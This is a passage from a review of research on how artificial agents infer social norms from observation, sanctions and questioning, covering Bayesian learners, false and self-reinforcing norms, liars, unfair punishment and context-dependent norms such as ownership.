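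When a complete list of candidates is available, the search is not clearly better than the older method. On the 2016 travel task, with 1% violations, its precision was 68% and its recall 90%, compared with 65% and 96% for the older method. With 30% violations, it was about seven points worse on precision and five on recall. Unlike the older method, it can handle norms that nobody could list in advance. However, the robot test covered only one pair of norms, and the grammar cannot express two obligations at once. The search also analyses a fixed batch of observations, whereas a newcomer has to act while learning.

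### Rules with conditions in a shared world

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave their agents more norms to learn and a more complicated world. They started from a Markov game, a model in which several agents act in a shared environment and each collects its own rewards. The current state and everyone's actions determine what is likely to happen next. To this they added each agent's beliefs about which norms the others follow and a penalty for breaking norms that it believes in.

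Their agents gather apples, which grow back faster when there are other apples nearby and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Each agent has its own territory and looks like a "cleaner", a "farmer" or an "egalitarian". The norms take two forms:

- A prohibition consists of an action and a postcondition, the result that makes the action a violation. An agent may not move to a cell if the cell holds apples and belongs to somebody else.
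- An obligation consists of a precondition that triggers it, a postcondition that fulfils it and a deadline. If the river is more than 30% dirty and the agent looks like a cleaner, it must have cleaned the river within 20 steps.

The learner considers 68 candidate norms of these kinds. They form about 3 × 10²⁰ possible sets, too many to score one by one, so it scores each norm separately. Its rules are richer than those in the 2016 work, but it has the same difficulty with norms that interact.

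To update a belief, the learner works out how valuable each action would be to another agent with the norm and without it. It assumes that agents choose an action with probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the action's value. Suppose an agent next to a neighbour's apple can take it (worth 1) or walk on to another (worth 0.5, because it is further away). If there is no norm against theft, the agent walks on 38% of the time. If there is one, with a penalty of 1 for breaking it, taking the apple is worth 0 and the agent walks on 62% of the time. Seeing the agent walk on therefore multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 1.65. The learner starts with a belief of 5% in each norm and treats a norm as learned at 95%, so with these invented values it would need to see 12 apples left alone. Each theft it saw would cancel out one of these observations.

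### How quickly newcomers learned

In the first experiment, one learner joined three experienced agents who followed two prohibitions and three obligations. There were no sanctions. The learner acquired most of these norms within 300 steps, whereas reinforcement learning without a model of the world had needed millions in earlier work. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the learner already knew how the world worked and had a list of candidate norms that included the correct ones.

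The learner did badly on the farmer's obligation to pay the cleaner, ending with an average belief of only 40% in that norm. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, and the learner took these failures as evidence that the norm did not exist.

It also believed in many norms that did not exist. These are its average precision and recall over 13 runs, this time counting norms:

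| Norms in force | After 75 steps | After 150 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% / 9% | 8% / 40% | 6% / 57% |
| 3 | 24% / 37% | 21% / 63% | 18% / 83% |
| 5 | 47% / 25% | 43% / 57% | 32% / 83% |

With five norms in force, the learner ended up with about four of them and roughly nine false ones. It ended up with about as many false norms when only one was in force. More observation improved recall but lowered precision.

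Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found two main reasons why the learner inferred false norms. Some false norms reflected conditions in the environment. The river seldom became more than 55% dirty because agents kept cleaning it, and the learner concluded that nobody was allowed to move when it was dirtier than that. Other false norms overlapped with real ones. An agent that must clean the river when it is 30% dirty will also be seen cleaning it at 40%, which supports a separate rule with a threshold of 40%. Because the learner tested each rule alone, it could not recognise that the first rule makes the second unnecessary, as an observer that compared whole sets could.

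In a second experiment, the researchers replaced agents as they died. The population had six agents, two in each role, and three of them knew the norms at the start. Each replacement, or "child", began with a 5% belief in every candidate norm. The prohibition on picking apples where few were left survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, since every newcomer had five others to learn from. The obligations died out, and even lifespans of 600 steps did not reliably preserve them, since a young cleaner could learn a cleaner's duties from only one other agent.

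Another likely cause was that these agents handled uncertainty by drawing a fresh set of norms to follow every ten steps, including each norm with a probability equal to their belief in it. Suppose a cleaner is 80% sure that it must clean the river, and can finish the job only if two consecutive draws include that norm. It will finish only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Its child sees a less consistent example, becomes less sure of the norm, and gives up more often.

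### How a group can come to believe in a norm nobody held

The learner assumes that all the other agents know the norms for certain and mostly follow them. It therefore doesn't need to infer what each agent believes, and it can pool evidence from all of them. The assumption is nearly true in a settled society with one newcomer.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also tested the assumption where it was false, in a group of three learners with no norms. The group still converged on shared norms within 300 steps. The average belief in some norms rose gradually as one agent and then another became convinced, until all three agreed. All three agents started with the same 5% belief in every candidate norm and diverged only later, although the researchers describe the result as convergence from beliefs that initially differ. The experiment does not show what would happen if two groups with firm beliefs in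 opposite norms met.

The norms came from the agents' own guesses. With 68 candidate norms at a probability of 5% each, an agent tries out an average of 3.4 at any moment, although no agent holds any of them. Suppose one agent is trying out "do not move when facing east" and stands still. The others assume that it knows the rules, so their belief in the norm rises a little. They then try it out more often, which the first agent takes as confirmation.

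Many of the resulting norms served no purpose. The ban on moving while facing east became established in six of the 13 runs, and a similar ban for west in four. (The paper's appendix gives these frequencies as 0.46% and 0.31%, but with 13 runs they must be proportions, not percentages.) A more useful norm, requiring egalitarians to clean a river that is more than 30% dirty, emerged in eight runs. The researchers attribute the useless norms to the built-in cost of breaking a norm, which keeps agents complying with a rule however little good it does.

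By the end of such a run, the belief is arguably correct, because all the agents now expect one another to stand still when facing east. But it was false when they formed it, and the procedure cannot distinguish discovering a norm from creating one. This matters in an open society that takes in many newcomers at once, since they may learn from one another's guesses as well as from established members.

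### Later attempts

Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*, ran into the same problem when they applied this approach to data from a vertigo clinic. They suspected that groups of agents were reinforcing one another's beliefs, so they added "practice verification", in which agents periodically try out the norms they believe in and adjust their beliefs based on the results. The agents had to find two real protocols, one requiring three diagnostic tests and the other regular attendance at teaching sessions, among a handful of made-up norms. After 5,000 steps, 20 agents had average beliefs of 87% and 80% in the two protocols, higher than in any of the made-up norms.

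However, the simulation rewarded agents for following the two real protocols and penalised them for breaking them, so verification could identify these protocols without any inference from what other agents did. Verification would help less with a norm that benefits someone other than the agent following it, or with an arbitrary norm that a society does enforce.

Language models can also generate candidates. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), a language model writes short programs that might explain another agent's behaviour, and a sampling procedure then gives more weight to the programs that predict its actions well. The language model replaces the grammar, so nobody has to write the rules for generating hypotheses by hand. However, the programs describe what an individual does, and a program for a habit may look the same as one for a norm.

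*Reading the Room* (2026) has a language-model newcomer infer what each other agent believes the norm is and whether that agent is teaching or enforcing it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner avoids these inferences by assuming that everyone shares the same norms. However, the newcomer's instructions state that a hidden norm exists and that the others know it.

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models infer norms without a dedicated algorithm. A newcomer spends 200 steps in a simulated café, shop or similar place with other agents, who follow one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as queueing in a zigzag. Every violation draws an immediate public sanction. The newcomer must then complete tasks in the same place without breaking the norm. The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded 55% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 44% of the time, but 91% when told the norm,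 so most of its difficulty lay in identifying the norm. Human participants reached 88%, although this figure counts only the best performance on each norm.

The models learned most from being sanctioned themselves, less from seeing others sanctioned, and almost nothing from seeing others comply, the evidence that the Bayesian learners mainly use. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within a certain distance of members of other groups, and it kept this belief while other agents made 173 such moves without being sanctioned. The benchmark sanctions every violation, so the first of those moves was enough to disprove the belief.

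## Distinguishing a norm from a habit, a preference or an unfair punishment

The evidence in the NormGym test contradicted GPT-5.6 Sol's false belief, so the belief was easy to refute. Other wrong explanations fit everything the observer has seen. Suppose that all the customers in a restaurant pay by card except one, who pays cash, and a waiter shouts at him. There may be a rule that customers must pay by card, or a rule against cash. There may also be no such rule, and customers may just find cards convenient while this waiter dislikes handling cash.

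### Two norms that fit the same behaviour

In an example from Cranefield and colleagues, b and c are the only routes from a to d, so a traveller who goes to b breaks both a ban on b and a duty to go to c. Every trip and every sanction therefore multiplies the odds of the two norms by the same factor, and if the odds start equal, they stay equal however many trips are observed.

This does no harm while there are only two routes, because an agent that believes in either norm goes through c. The difference matters once a third route opens through e, or once the agent moves to a place with a third route where the same norm applies.

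| | If the real norm is "do not go to b" | If the real norm is "go to c" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent believes "do not go to b" | No mistake | May go through e and incur a sanction |
| Agent believes "go to c" | Avoids e for no reason | No mistake |

A cautious agent can obey both norms by continuing to go through c, which has little drawback unless that route is long. If c closes, this no longer works, because the ban still allows e but the duty leaves no permitted route. In the model of Cranefield and colleagues, a compliant agent with no permitted route abandons its goal.

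Watching other travellers at the new junction would soon settle the question. With the paper's values (99% compliance and near-certain enforcement), one unpunished trip through e favours the ban over the duty by a factor of about 7,500. A trip through c favours the duty by only a factor of two, so it takes about 13 of those to offset one trip through e.

There may also be no right answer yet. If a restaurant's staff have only dealt with cash and cards, they may have no view about customers who pay by phone. "No cash" and "cards only" would then be two descriptions of one expectation, and the staff would have to decide whether it allows payment by phone.

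### Norm or preference?

Savarimuthu (2011), in *Norm Learning in Multi-agent Societies*, argues that two common types of learning agent cannot consider whether others do something because they like it or because of a norm. Agents that imitate the majority have no concept of others' expectations. Agents that learn from rewards treat whichever strategy yields the highest reward as the norm.

Tan and Ong propose a way to distinguish norms from preferences in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*. They imagine a visitor to a foreign cafeteria who sees a diner carry a tray to a return station at the far end of the room. The diner might enjoy returning trays, but that seems unlikely, so the visitor suspects a norm. Behaviour that goes against people's apparent interests is evidence of a norm because preferences explain it badly.

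The size of this effect depends on how many people would want to do the thing anyway. Suppose diners return their trays at these (invented) rates:

| | With a norm | Without a norm |
|---|---|---|
| Diner wants to return the tray | 95% | 80% |
| Diner does not want to | 60% | 10% |

If the return station is next to the tables and half the diners want to use it, 77.5% of diners return their trays when there is a norm and 45% do when there isn't. Seeing one diner return a tray therefore multiplies the odds that a norm exists by 1.7. If the station is at the far end and only one diner in ten wants to walk there, 63.5% return their trays with a norm in force and 17% without one, so seeing one diner do it multiplies the odds by 3.7.

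Tan and Ong also assume that a norm applies to everyone in the same social context, whereas desires belong to individuals. An observer can therefore pool evidence from several people about a norm, but not about their desires. Ten diners who each return a tray across the room would multiply the odds by about 530,000.

This reasoning fails if the diners share a preference. Suppose 95% of them are tidy and want to return their trays. Each return should then multiply the odds of a norm by only 1.2, and ten returns by about seven. An observer that still believes only one diner in ten wants to return a tray will become almost certain of a norm that may not exist. The observer could make the same mistake about the restaurant's front door if nearly all the customers use it because it is closer to the car park. To avoid this, the observer needs to know what people would want without a norm, and a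 newcomer has little basis for estimating that.

### How people make the inference

Tan and Ong tested whether people reason in this way. Their models have an actor, who complies with a possible norm or doesn't, and a judge, who sees a violation and objects or stays silent. Each has a desire of their own, and the models differ in how the norm affects behaviour:

- In the fully connected model, a norm changes what people want and also affects their actions directly.
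- In the joint effect model, norms and desires both affect actions, but norms don't change desires.
- In the desire mediation model, a norm affects actions only by changing what people want.

Tan and Ong recruited 200 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Participants read about a diner who leaves a tray on the table and a pedestrian who drops crumpled paper in the street. For each story, some participants estimated how likely the norm and the desires were beforehand, and how likely each action was given these. Tan and Ong used those estimates in the models to predict what a separate group of about 50 would conclude from the actions. The table gives the correlation between the predictions and that group's average answers, including for two cut-down models.

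| Model | Returning a tray | Not littering |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Tan and Ong favour the fully connected model, and their better evidence for it is the participants' direct estimates. Participants thought a norm made someone more likely to return a tray whether or not that person wanted to, which counts against desire mediation. They also thought a norm made people more likely to *want* to return trays, which counts against the joint effect model.

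The correlations are less decisive. The fully connected model did best on littering but worst of the three main models on trays, where it only equalled the model without norms. The design yields only eight average answers per story, so a gap such as 0.944 against 0.981 means little. Tan and Ong suggest that littering separates the models better because a prohibition tends to conflict with what people want. That fits the idea that norms are easiest to see when they go against self-interest.

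If the fully connected model is right, it also limits that idea, because people who have absorbed a norm want to comply with it. A diner who returns a tray cheerfully may still be following a norm.

The experiment tested only part of norm identification. Participants rated a norm that the researchers had already put into words, whereas a newcomer has to come up with the possible norm unaided. Before seeing anybody act, many participants were also already certain that the norm existed. Tan and Ong recommend repeating the study in a more alien setting, where people have no idea what the norms might be.

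### When everyone conforms to what nobody wants

When people conform to what they think others want, their behaviour can mislead an observer about what anybody wants. Psychologists call the gap between what people believe others want and what others actually want "pluralistic ignorance". *Social norms as an interactive process* (Chen, Bosse and Woensdregt, 2024) gives the example of college students who believe that most of their peers want to drink heavily, when only a few do.

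In an invented example, 10% of students enjoy heavy drinking, but every student believes that 90% do. Each student follows their own taste half the time and the supposed norm the other half. Half of the drinking is then heavy (0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 90%), and a newcomer who assumes that students drink the way they enjoy drinking concludes that half of them enjoy heavy drinking.

A newcomer who knows that students conform could correct for this only if it also knew what the students believe. Using their actual estimate of 90%, the newcomer would calculate the right answer, 10%. If it instead assumed that the students share its own estimate of 50%, it would get 50%, which would appear to confirm its mistaken estimate.

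Chen and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulation of 50 agents, divided equally among five levels of taste for drinking. Agents saw one another drink, inferred each drinker's taste and updated their beliefs about the population. In some runs they assumed that behaviour directly reflected taste. In others they allowed for conformity, assuming that the drinker conformed as much as they did and held the same beliefs about the population. The second method matched how the agents actually chose their drinks, except that their beliefs about the population differed. Yet at medium and high levels of conformity it identified tastes less accurately than the first, because small differences in agents' early experience reinforced themselves.

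This doesn't show that taking behaviour at face value is safe. Agents that did so also misjudged individuals more often as conformity rose, but they still correctly believed that tastes in the population were diverse. The even split probably helped, since mistakes about light drinkers and heavy drinkers could offset each other. In the student example, all the mistakes go in the same direction.

If the students expect one another to drink heavily, there is a norm by the usual definition, even if they all dislike it. An observer that reports this norm is correct, and is wrong only if it adds that the students approve. It may then expect the norm to survive an open conversation about drinking, although one student admitting to disliking it might be enough to end it.

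### What an unfair punishment looks like

A sanction shows that somebody cared enough to object, but it does not prove that a norm is in force, because the punisher may be acting on a personal preference. In Tan and Ong's tray story, the judge might ask the diner to return the tray because of a norm, or because the judge personally wants it returned.

Cranefield and colleagues account for malice and private standards with a single parameter, a 1% chance of an unfair punishment at any step. This works when unfair punishments come from random bad temper. With their values, and counting only the evidence from sanctions, the odds of a false norm rise in the long run only if other agents punish more than about 46% of the people who break it. A waiter who shouts at 1% of customers, whatever they do, is far below that rate.

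The 1% rate can even accommodate some bias. Suppose one of four waiters shouts at everyone who pays cash, and each waiter serves a quarter of the customers. An observer who sees the whole restaurant sees about 25% of cash payers punished and rejects the norm. But an observer sitting in that waiter's section sees nearly all of them punished, and three shouts are enough to raise the odds of a ban on cash from 0.5 to about 470,000.

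Raising the assumed rate of unfair punishment to 20% would cut the odds after three shouts to about 60. It would also make every genuine sanction a twentieth as informative. The observer would still come to believe in the ban if it saw more than about 71% of cash payers punished. The formula assumes that unfair punishments occur independently, but a biased punisher objects to the same thing every time.

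Coordinated punishers are harder still to detect. If all four waiters agree to shout at cash payers, the observer sees the same pattern wherever it sits. It can't tell that only four people ever object, because the method records each signal but not who sent it. EMIL-A's input does include the source. Cranefield and colleagues used the random 1% rate in all their experiments, so they did not test biased or coordinated punishers.

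Even a full record of who punished whom might not show whether a norm exists, because sanctions alone don't show what everyone else expects. In the littering park, the four punishers could produce the same record whether or not the other 96 agents shared their standard.

### Asking other agents

Researchers have suggested several ways to check a suspected norm, but have tested few of them against the problems above.

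| Remedy | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|
| Ask a neighbour | Part of the park and restaurant simulations, without liars |
| Ask several neighbours | Effect on speed, without liars |
| Weight informants and punishers by trust | Nothing, only proposed |
| Break the suspected norm | Nothing, only proposed |

In the restaurant simulation, an agent asks a nearby agent whether the highest-scoring candidate on its own list is a norm. It accepts the norm if the answer is yes; otherwise it moves the candidate to the bottom of the list and asks about the next one. Asking can also distinguish between norms that no observation could, such as "no cash" and "cards only", provided the neighbour understands the question.

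The Otago group varied how many neighbours each agent could ask, from one to ten. The tipping norm spread through the society faster when agents could ask more neighbours. The experiment measured speed, not accuracy, and none of the agents lied. All the agents were inferring norms for themselves, so a neighbour's "yes" might be based on the same shout that prompted the question.

The group proposed asking many neighbours as a defence against liars but left it for future work. How well this works would depend on how the agent combined the answers. Suppose one neighbour in five lies and the agent asks five neighbours about a norm that doesn't exist. If a single "yes" is enough, the agent accepts the false norm 67% of the time, compared with 20% if it asks only one neighbour. If it requires a majority, it accepts the false norm 6% of the time.

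The 6% figure assumes that neighbours lie independently. An agent that asks whoever is closest may be questioning a group of friends who all tell the same lie. Honest neighbours can also share a mistake. Students who wrongly believe that their peers like heavy drinking would all say so, and asking more students would only make the agent more confident in the wrong answer.

### How much damage liars can do

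In *Aspects of Active Norm Learning and the Effect of Lying*, Savarimuthu, Arulanandam and Purvis (2011) simulated 100 agents learning whether to drive on the left or the right. The payoff was 1 when two agents chose the same side and −1 when they didn't. In the main experiment, agents learned by watching others and by asking them which side was the norm. Some agents lied when asked.

After 200 rounds, all the agents had settled on one side in every run with up to 25 liars. But the agreement often didn't last. Once everyone drove on the same side, liars persuaded some honest agents to switch, and these agents gradually switched back after they saw that switching didn't benefit them. When the researchers required the agreement to last, the agents reliably achieved it only with two liars or fewer. When the researchers required only 80% of agents to agree, the limit was 11 liars.

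When agents also learned from their own collisions, the maximum number of liars compatible with 80% agreement fell from 11 to two. Savarimuthu and colleagues explain that the extra learning made the convention both form and break down faster.

These limits don't carry over directly to norm identification, because the agents were creating a convention rather than discovering an existing norm. The requirement that all 100 agents agree is also very strict, since one deceived agent is enough to break it. But the simulation shows the danger of treating advice as experience. An agent that heard "drive on the left" updated its estimate as though it had driven on the left and received the full payoff, and it never learned which informants had misled it.

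An honest answer can also cause problems. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) describes a system that learns norms from instructions in ordinary language. It combines the evidence using Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets a learner leave part of its belief uncommitted when it knows little. The paper leaves open how to keep such a system from learning undesirable norms, such as outdated gender standards. Checking for lies would not help, because a teacher may report such a norm accurately.

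### Weighting by trust

Cranefield and colleagues propose that an observer use trust to decide how much weight to give each punisher. The observer would expect trusted agents to comply with norms and untrustworthy ones to be sanctioned more often. It would then give less weight to punishers who often object to trusted agents, and more to those who object to untrustworthy ones. The researchers think this should be fairly easy to add, since many trust systems already use Bayesian methods.

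This could deal with the waiter who hates cash, if he often shouts at customers whom the observer has reason to trust. But a newcomer has no history with anyone, and it can't use compliance to judge who is trustworthy until it knows the norms it is trying to identify.

The proposal could also make bias worse. Suppose a group of waiters regularly shouts at foreigners for no good reason. If the observer lowers its trust in people who attract many sanctions, it will distrust the foreigners. It will then give the waiters more weight, because they object to people it distrusts. A safer design would base trust on something other than sanctions, such as whether an agent's past answers were true.

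### Breaking the norm to see what happens

The Otago group also suggests that an agent could deliberately break a suspected norm and see whether anyone objects. Li, Petruchik and colleagues came closest to testing this with "practice verification", in which agents tried following suspected norms instead of breaking them.

Breaking a suspected norm would be a good way to find out whether it is only a habit or a shared preference. If a customer leaves through the garden and nobody complains, the customer has evidence against a norm of using the front door, which watching a thousand people use that door could not provide. If enforcement is nearly certain, a single test is strong evidence either way. If waiters punish only half of offenders, the agent would need five unpunished violations to reduce the odds of a norm by a factor of 32.

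The method is less reliable at distinguishing norms from private standards. A customer who pays cash to test whether it is allowed, and happens to pay a waiter who hates coins, will conclude that cash is banned. Paying different waiters on different days would show that only one of them objects, but it wouldn't help if they had all agreed to object.

An agent can't test every possible action. Savarimuthu points out that there may be too many, and that some may be undesirable to try. He suggests that an agent could instead start from sanctions it incurs by accident. An agent punished after dropping litter would mark littering as a possible offence, then watch whether others are punished for it too.

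Deliberate tests can also mislead other observers. If a newcomer leaves without tipping as an experiment and the waiter lets it go, anyone else trying to work out the norms sees an unpunished violation and can't tell that it was a test.

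## Tying a norm to the context in which it holds

A customer who pays cash as a test and hears no complaint learns that this restaurant accepts cash, but not whether the restaurant next door or a taxi driver would. To use the result elsewhere, an agent has to store the norm together with its context, the circumstances that determine whether the norm applies.

### A condition, an operator and an action

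*Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, 2017) represents a norm as a context C, a deontic operator D (obligatory, forbidden or permissible) and an action or state A. For example, if C is "library", D is "forbidden" and A is "talking loudly", the norm is that talking loudly is forbidden in a library.

The context can also be a list of conditions, as in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026), where every condition must be true before the norm becomes active. This can be too strict. If the conditions for a library were bookshelves, desks and a librarian, the norm against loud talking would lapse whenever the librarian left. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* therefore suggests that an agent should use whatever features it can see to estimate how likely it is to be in a given context.

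The 2026 format also records whose norm it is. If Karli says "You may share my prescriptions with my husband", the system stores the permission as Karli's, so it doesn't become a general rule about prescriptions.

### Belief as an interval

Sarathy and colleagues use Dempster–Shafer theory to attach an interval [α, β] to each norm. The lower end, called belief, is the share of the evidence that supports the norm. The upper end, called plausibility, is 1 minus the share that counts against it. The gap between them is the share that neither supports the norm nor counts against it.

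Suppose an observer trying to learn whether talking is allowed in a library has ten equally reliable pieces of evidence. Three suggest that it is, five suggest that it isn't, and two are unclear, such as a man whispering into his phone on the way out. The belief that talking is allowed is 0.3 and its plausibility is 1 − 0.5, so the interval is [0.3, 0.5]. A single probability of 50% could describe either an observer with no evidence, whose interval is [0, 1], or one with plenty of clear but evenly split evidence, whose interval is [0.5, 0.5].

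The learning algorithm takes one source at a time, which might be a person or a sign, and notes whether that source endorses each norm. It then averages the old values with the new evidence:

new belief = p₁ × old belief + p₂ × (1 for a yes, 0 for a no)

It updates plausibility in the same way. The weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1. If p₂ is 0.1, a yes moves the interval from [0, 1] to [0.1, 1], and a no then moves it to [0.09, 0.9]. Every clear answer, yes or no, narrows the interval by a tenth of its current width.

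The width of the interval therefore shows how much evidence the agent has, but not whether people agree. Sarathy and colleagues say that the uncertainty left at the end reflects imperfect agreement among people, but their results don't support this. For an agent that always knew where it was, the interval was 0.37 wide both for reading in a library, which everybody thought was permitted, and for talking there, which 42% thought was permitted.

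### A library, a boardroom and the doorway between them

The evidence came from an experiment in which 360 people looked at photographs of everyday scenes. Some of them judged whether each of 14 actions was permitted there, and the algorithm treated their answers as its observations. Because the simulated agents learned from these judgments, they never had to decide whether somebody who talks in a library shows that talking is allowed or is breaking the rule.

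Two agents "walked" from a library into a boardroom. Agent 1 always knew which room it was in. Agent 2 was unsure around the doorway, and counted what it observed there towards both rooms to varying degrees. The researchers set its level of certainty by hand. These are some of the final intervals:

| Is it permitted? | People who said yes | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in the library | 42% | 0.27 to 0.64 | 0.57 to 0.78 |
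| Talking in the boardroom | 100% | 0.62 to 1.00 | 0.69 to 0.91 |
| Walking in the library | 91% | 0.57 to 0.94 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Walking in the boardroom | 32% | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.33 to 0.55 |
| Drinking in the library | No data | 0 to 1 | 0.29 to 0.89 |

Agent 1's intervals include the human figure in all ten cases where there is one. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because an interval updated in this way always includes the share of yes answers the agent has received (weighted towards recent ones). Agent 2's intervals include the human figure in only four cases, although three of the six misses are tiny. Answers about the boardroom had influenced its beliefs about the library, so it concluded that talking in the library was probably fine. It also formed a view about drinking there without any evidence from the library.

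Agent 2 was also more confident. Where both rooms had data, its intervals were about 0.22 wide, compared with 0.37 for Agent 1. Agent 2 used each observation made in the doorway for both rooms, though it belonged to only one, and so collected more evidence from the same walk. The researchers predicted this narrowing, but they also expected an agent that was unsure of its context to be less certain about the norms, as it surely should be. They suggest that Agent 2 could correct itself by comparing its intervals with the human consensus, but a newcomer wouldn't have those figures.

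### How specific norms are to a scene

In an earlier experiment by the same group, 100 people looked at photographs and typed what one is allowed, not allowed or supposed to do in each scene. The researchers took the seven most common answers of each kind for each of eight scenes. Among these answers, 95% of the prescriptions (what one is supposed to do) and 84% of the permissions appeared in only one scene.

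*Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, 2021) reports a fuller version with 119 people, using the ten most common answers. This time, 87.5% of prescriptions and 82.5% of permissions were unique to one scene, but only 48.8% of prohibitions were.

The 95% figure overstates how rarely an agent can carry a prescription from one place to another, because the experiment counted the norms that people mention, not all those that apply. Malle and colleagues point out that murder is forbidden on every beach, but nobody needs a rule against it specifically for beaches. They also chose distinct scenes, including a cave, a boardroom, a vegetable harvest and a public toilet. More similar settings, such as two restaurants, would presumably share far more norms.

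A direct test of transfer gives a milder result. In *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (2017), Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues report that people judged 66.1% of actions imported from other scenes permissible, compared with 97.2% of a scene's own actions. The figure for imported actions was 75% on a jogging path but only 43% in a library, where one such action was eating, taken from the beach scene. An agent that assumed its old permissions still held would be right about two-thirds of the time, and less often in a strict place.

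Prohibitions look safer to carry over than permissions, since about half of them recur even across such different scenes. Wrongly keeping a prohibition is also a less serious mistake than wrongly keeping a permission, because the agent misses out on something harmless rather than risking a sanction.

Scene-specific norms can also help an agent work out which scene it is in. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* proposes, without testing the idea, that a few recognised norms could identify the context, which would then suggest what other norms to expect. Suppose eight scenes are equally likely, and only one prescribes a particular action, which 60% of people perform in that scene and 5% perform elsewhere. Seeing one person do it raises the probability of that scene from 12.5% to 63%, and seeing a second raises it to 95%.

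The context also includes who is bound by the norm. *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* describes an experiment in which 480 adults saw examples of people in invented groups breaking an invented rule. Their judgements of how widely the rule applied depended on the statistics of the violations and on what they knew about social categories. The paper's computational analysis suggests that the judgements also depended on a prior expectation that norms apply broadly.

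### Contexts that an agent can perceive

Sarathy and colleagues gave their agents the names of the two rooms. In *Identifying Conditional Norms in Multi-agent Societies*, Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues had agents measure part of the context themselves. In their simulated park, littering was forbidden only within 10 metres of a bin. Once an agent had identified the norm by mining sanctions, it noted how far each punished litterer had been from the nearest bin and kept the largest of these distances.

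All 20 agents had identified the norm by iteration 270, but they didn't all have the right distance until iteration 410. One agent identified the norm at iteration 90 but set the limit at 6 metres, and didn't correct this to 10 metres until iteration 380. Until then, it could have been punished unexpectedly for dropping litter 8 metres from a bin. Agents learned the distance faster when they could ask a neighbour.

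Keeping the largest distance makes the method fragile. One unfair punishment 18 metres from a bin would set the limit at 18, and unpunished littering at 15 metres would never lower it while the agent still held the norm. The researchers also assumed that the agents already knew from experience that bins mattered, so the agents didn't have to discover this.

Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, used a camera instead. They drove a Pepper robot through ten rooms on a university campus, two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. The robot compared what it saw with its stored categories and either named one or labeled the room as new. It was right about four of the five new categories and four of the five familiar ones. The experimenter then typed in the correct category, and the robot asked up to three questions about which of its six actions were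 permitted there. This correction kept the robot from storing norms under the wrong kind of room, so the experiment doesn't show how much its recognition errors would have harmed the norms it learned.

### Ownership, which no camera can see

Sometimes the circumstance that determines whether a norm applies isn't visible. Whether a robot may throw away a mug depends on who owns it, and two identical mugs can have different owners. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) presents a system that learns both who owns what and which norms follow from ownership.

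The system stores rules such as "forbid trash if owned by anyone", permissions for particular objects, and the probability that each person owns each object. If it is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, the rule forbids throwing the wallet away to a degree of 0.75. The robot obeys the rule if this degree is above a threshold the user sets.

To learn a rule, the system starts from a blanket ban and adds conditions until the rule covers few of the actions that people have allowed. In one demonstration, a person stopped the robot from picking up three owned blocks and let it pick up an unowned one. The robot inferred that it must not pick up anything that somebody owns.

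The robot can also infer an object's owner from a prohibition. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that a mug is Casey's and, independently, a 20% chance that it is Blake's. If the only rule is against throwing away owned objects, the robot expects a prohibition with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. When somebody tells it not to throw the mug away, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability that the mug is Casey's to 0.3/0.44, or 68%. If the mug is red and another rule protects red objects, the robot learns nothing about the owner from the prohibition, and the probability stays at 30%.

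An unexpected prohibition may instead mean that the system's rules are wrong. Tan and colleagues use a rule of thumb to decide between the two explanations. The system looks for new rules only if more than 10% of the permissions it has received conflict with its current rules. Otherwise, it revises its beliefs about owners.

They tested the system in simulation with 20 coloured blocks and three people, who owned five blocks each. The rules forbade throwing away owned blocks, picking up the second person's blocks and collecting red blocks. The table shows how often the learned rules gave the right verdict, averaged over 100 trials. (The paper's text gives the middle condition as 75%, but its table says 50%.)

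| Share of permissions provided | Owners known for certain | Owners known with 40% to 80% certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| 50% | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| 25% | 78.7% | 76.1% |

A system that assumed everything was allowed would score 58.3%. Uncertainty about owners lowered the robot's score by about ten points when it had plenty of examples, but hardly at all when it had few.

The evidence that the system can infer the hidden relation is weaker. After learning the owners of half the blocks, it predicted the owners of the rest with 90.4% accuracy from their position, colour and recent handling. When inference from rules was added, accuracy was 89.7%. Tan and colleagues explain that this test supplied the owners along with the permissions, so there was little left to infer. They say the system also finds the right owners from permissions alone, but they omit those results.

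In a final test, the robot had to clear the blocks while learning from corrections. When throwing blocks away, it made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. When collecting them, the averages were 6.3 and 8.75. During collection, it heard only about the second person's property, because no other ownership mattered for that task. Its rules were then 97.5% accurate, but its beliefs about owners were only 34% accurate. Such a robot would follow the local norms well but be badly prepared for a new task that depended on who owned the other blocks.

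The robot also takes people at their word. In a video demonstration, it refuses to throw away an object that belongs to the first user, but throws it away once a second user claims to be the sole owner.

### When the deciding feature is missing

These studies get the context from three sources, and in each the designers or a human helper supply part of it:

| Source of the context | Study | What the agent still receives from people |
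|---|---|---|
| A label from the designer | Sarathy and colleagues | The name of each room, and how sure to be of it |
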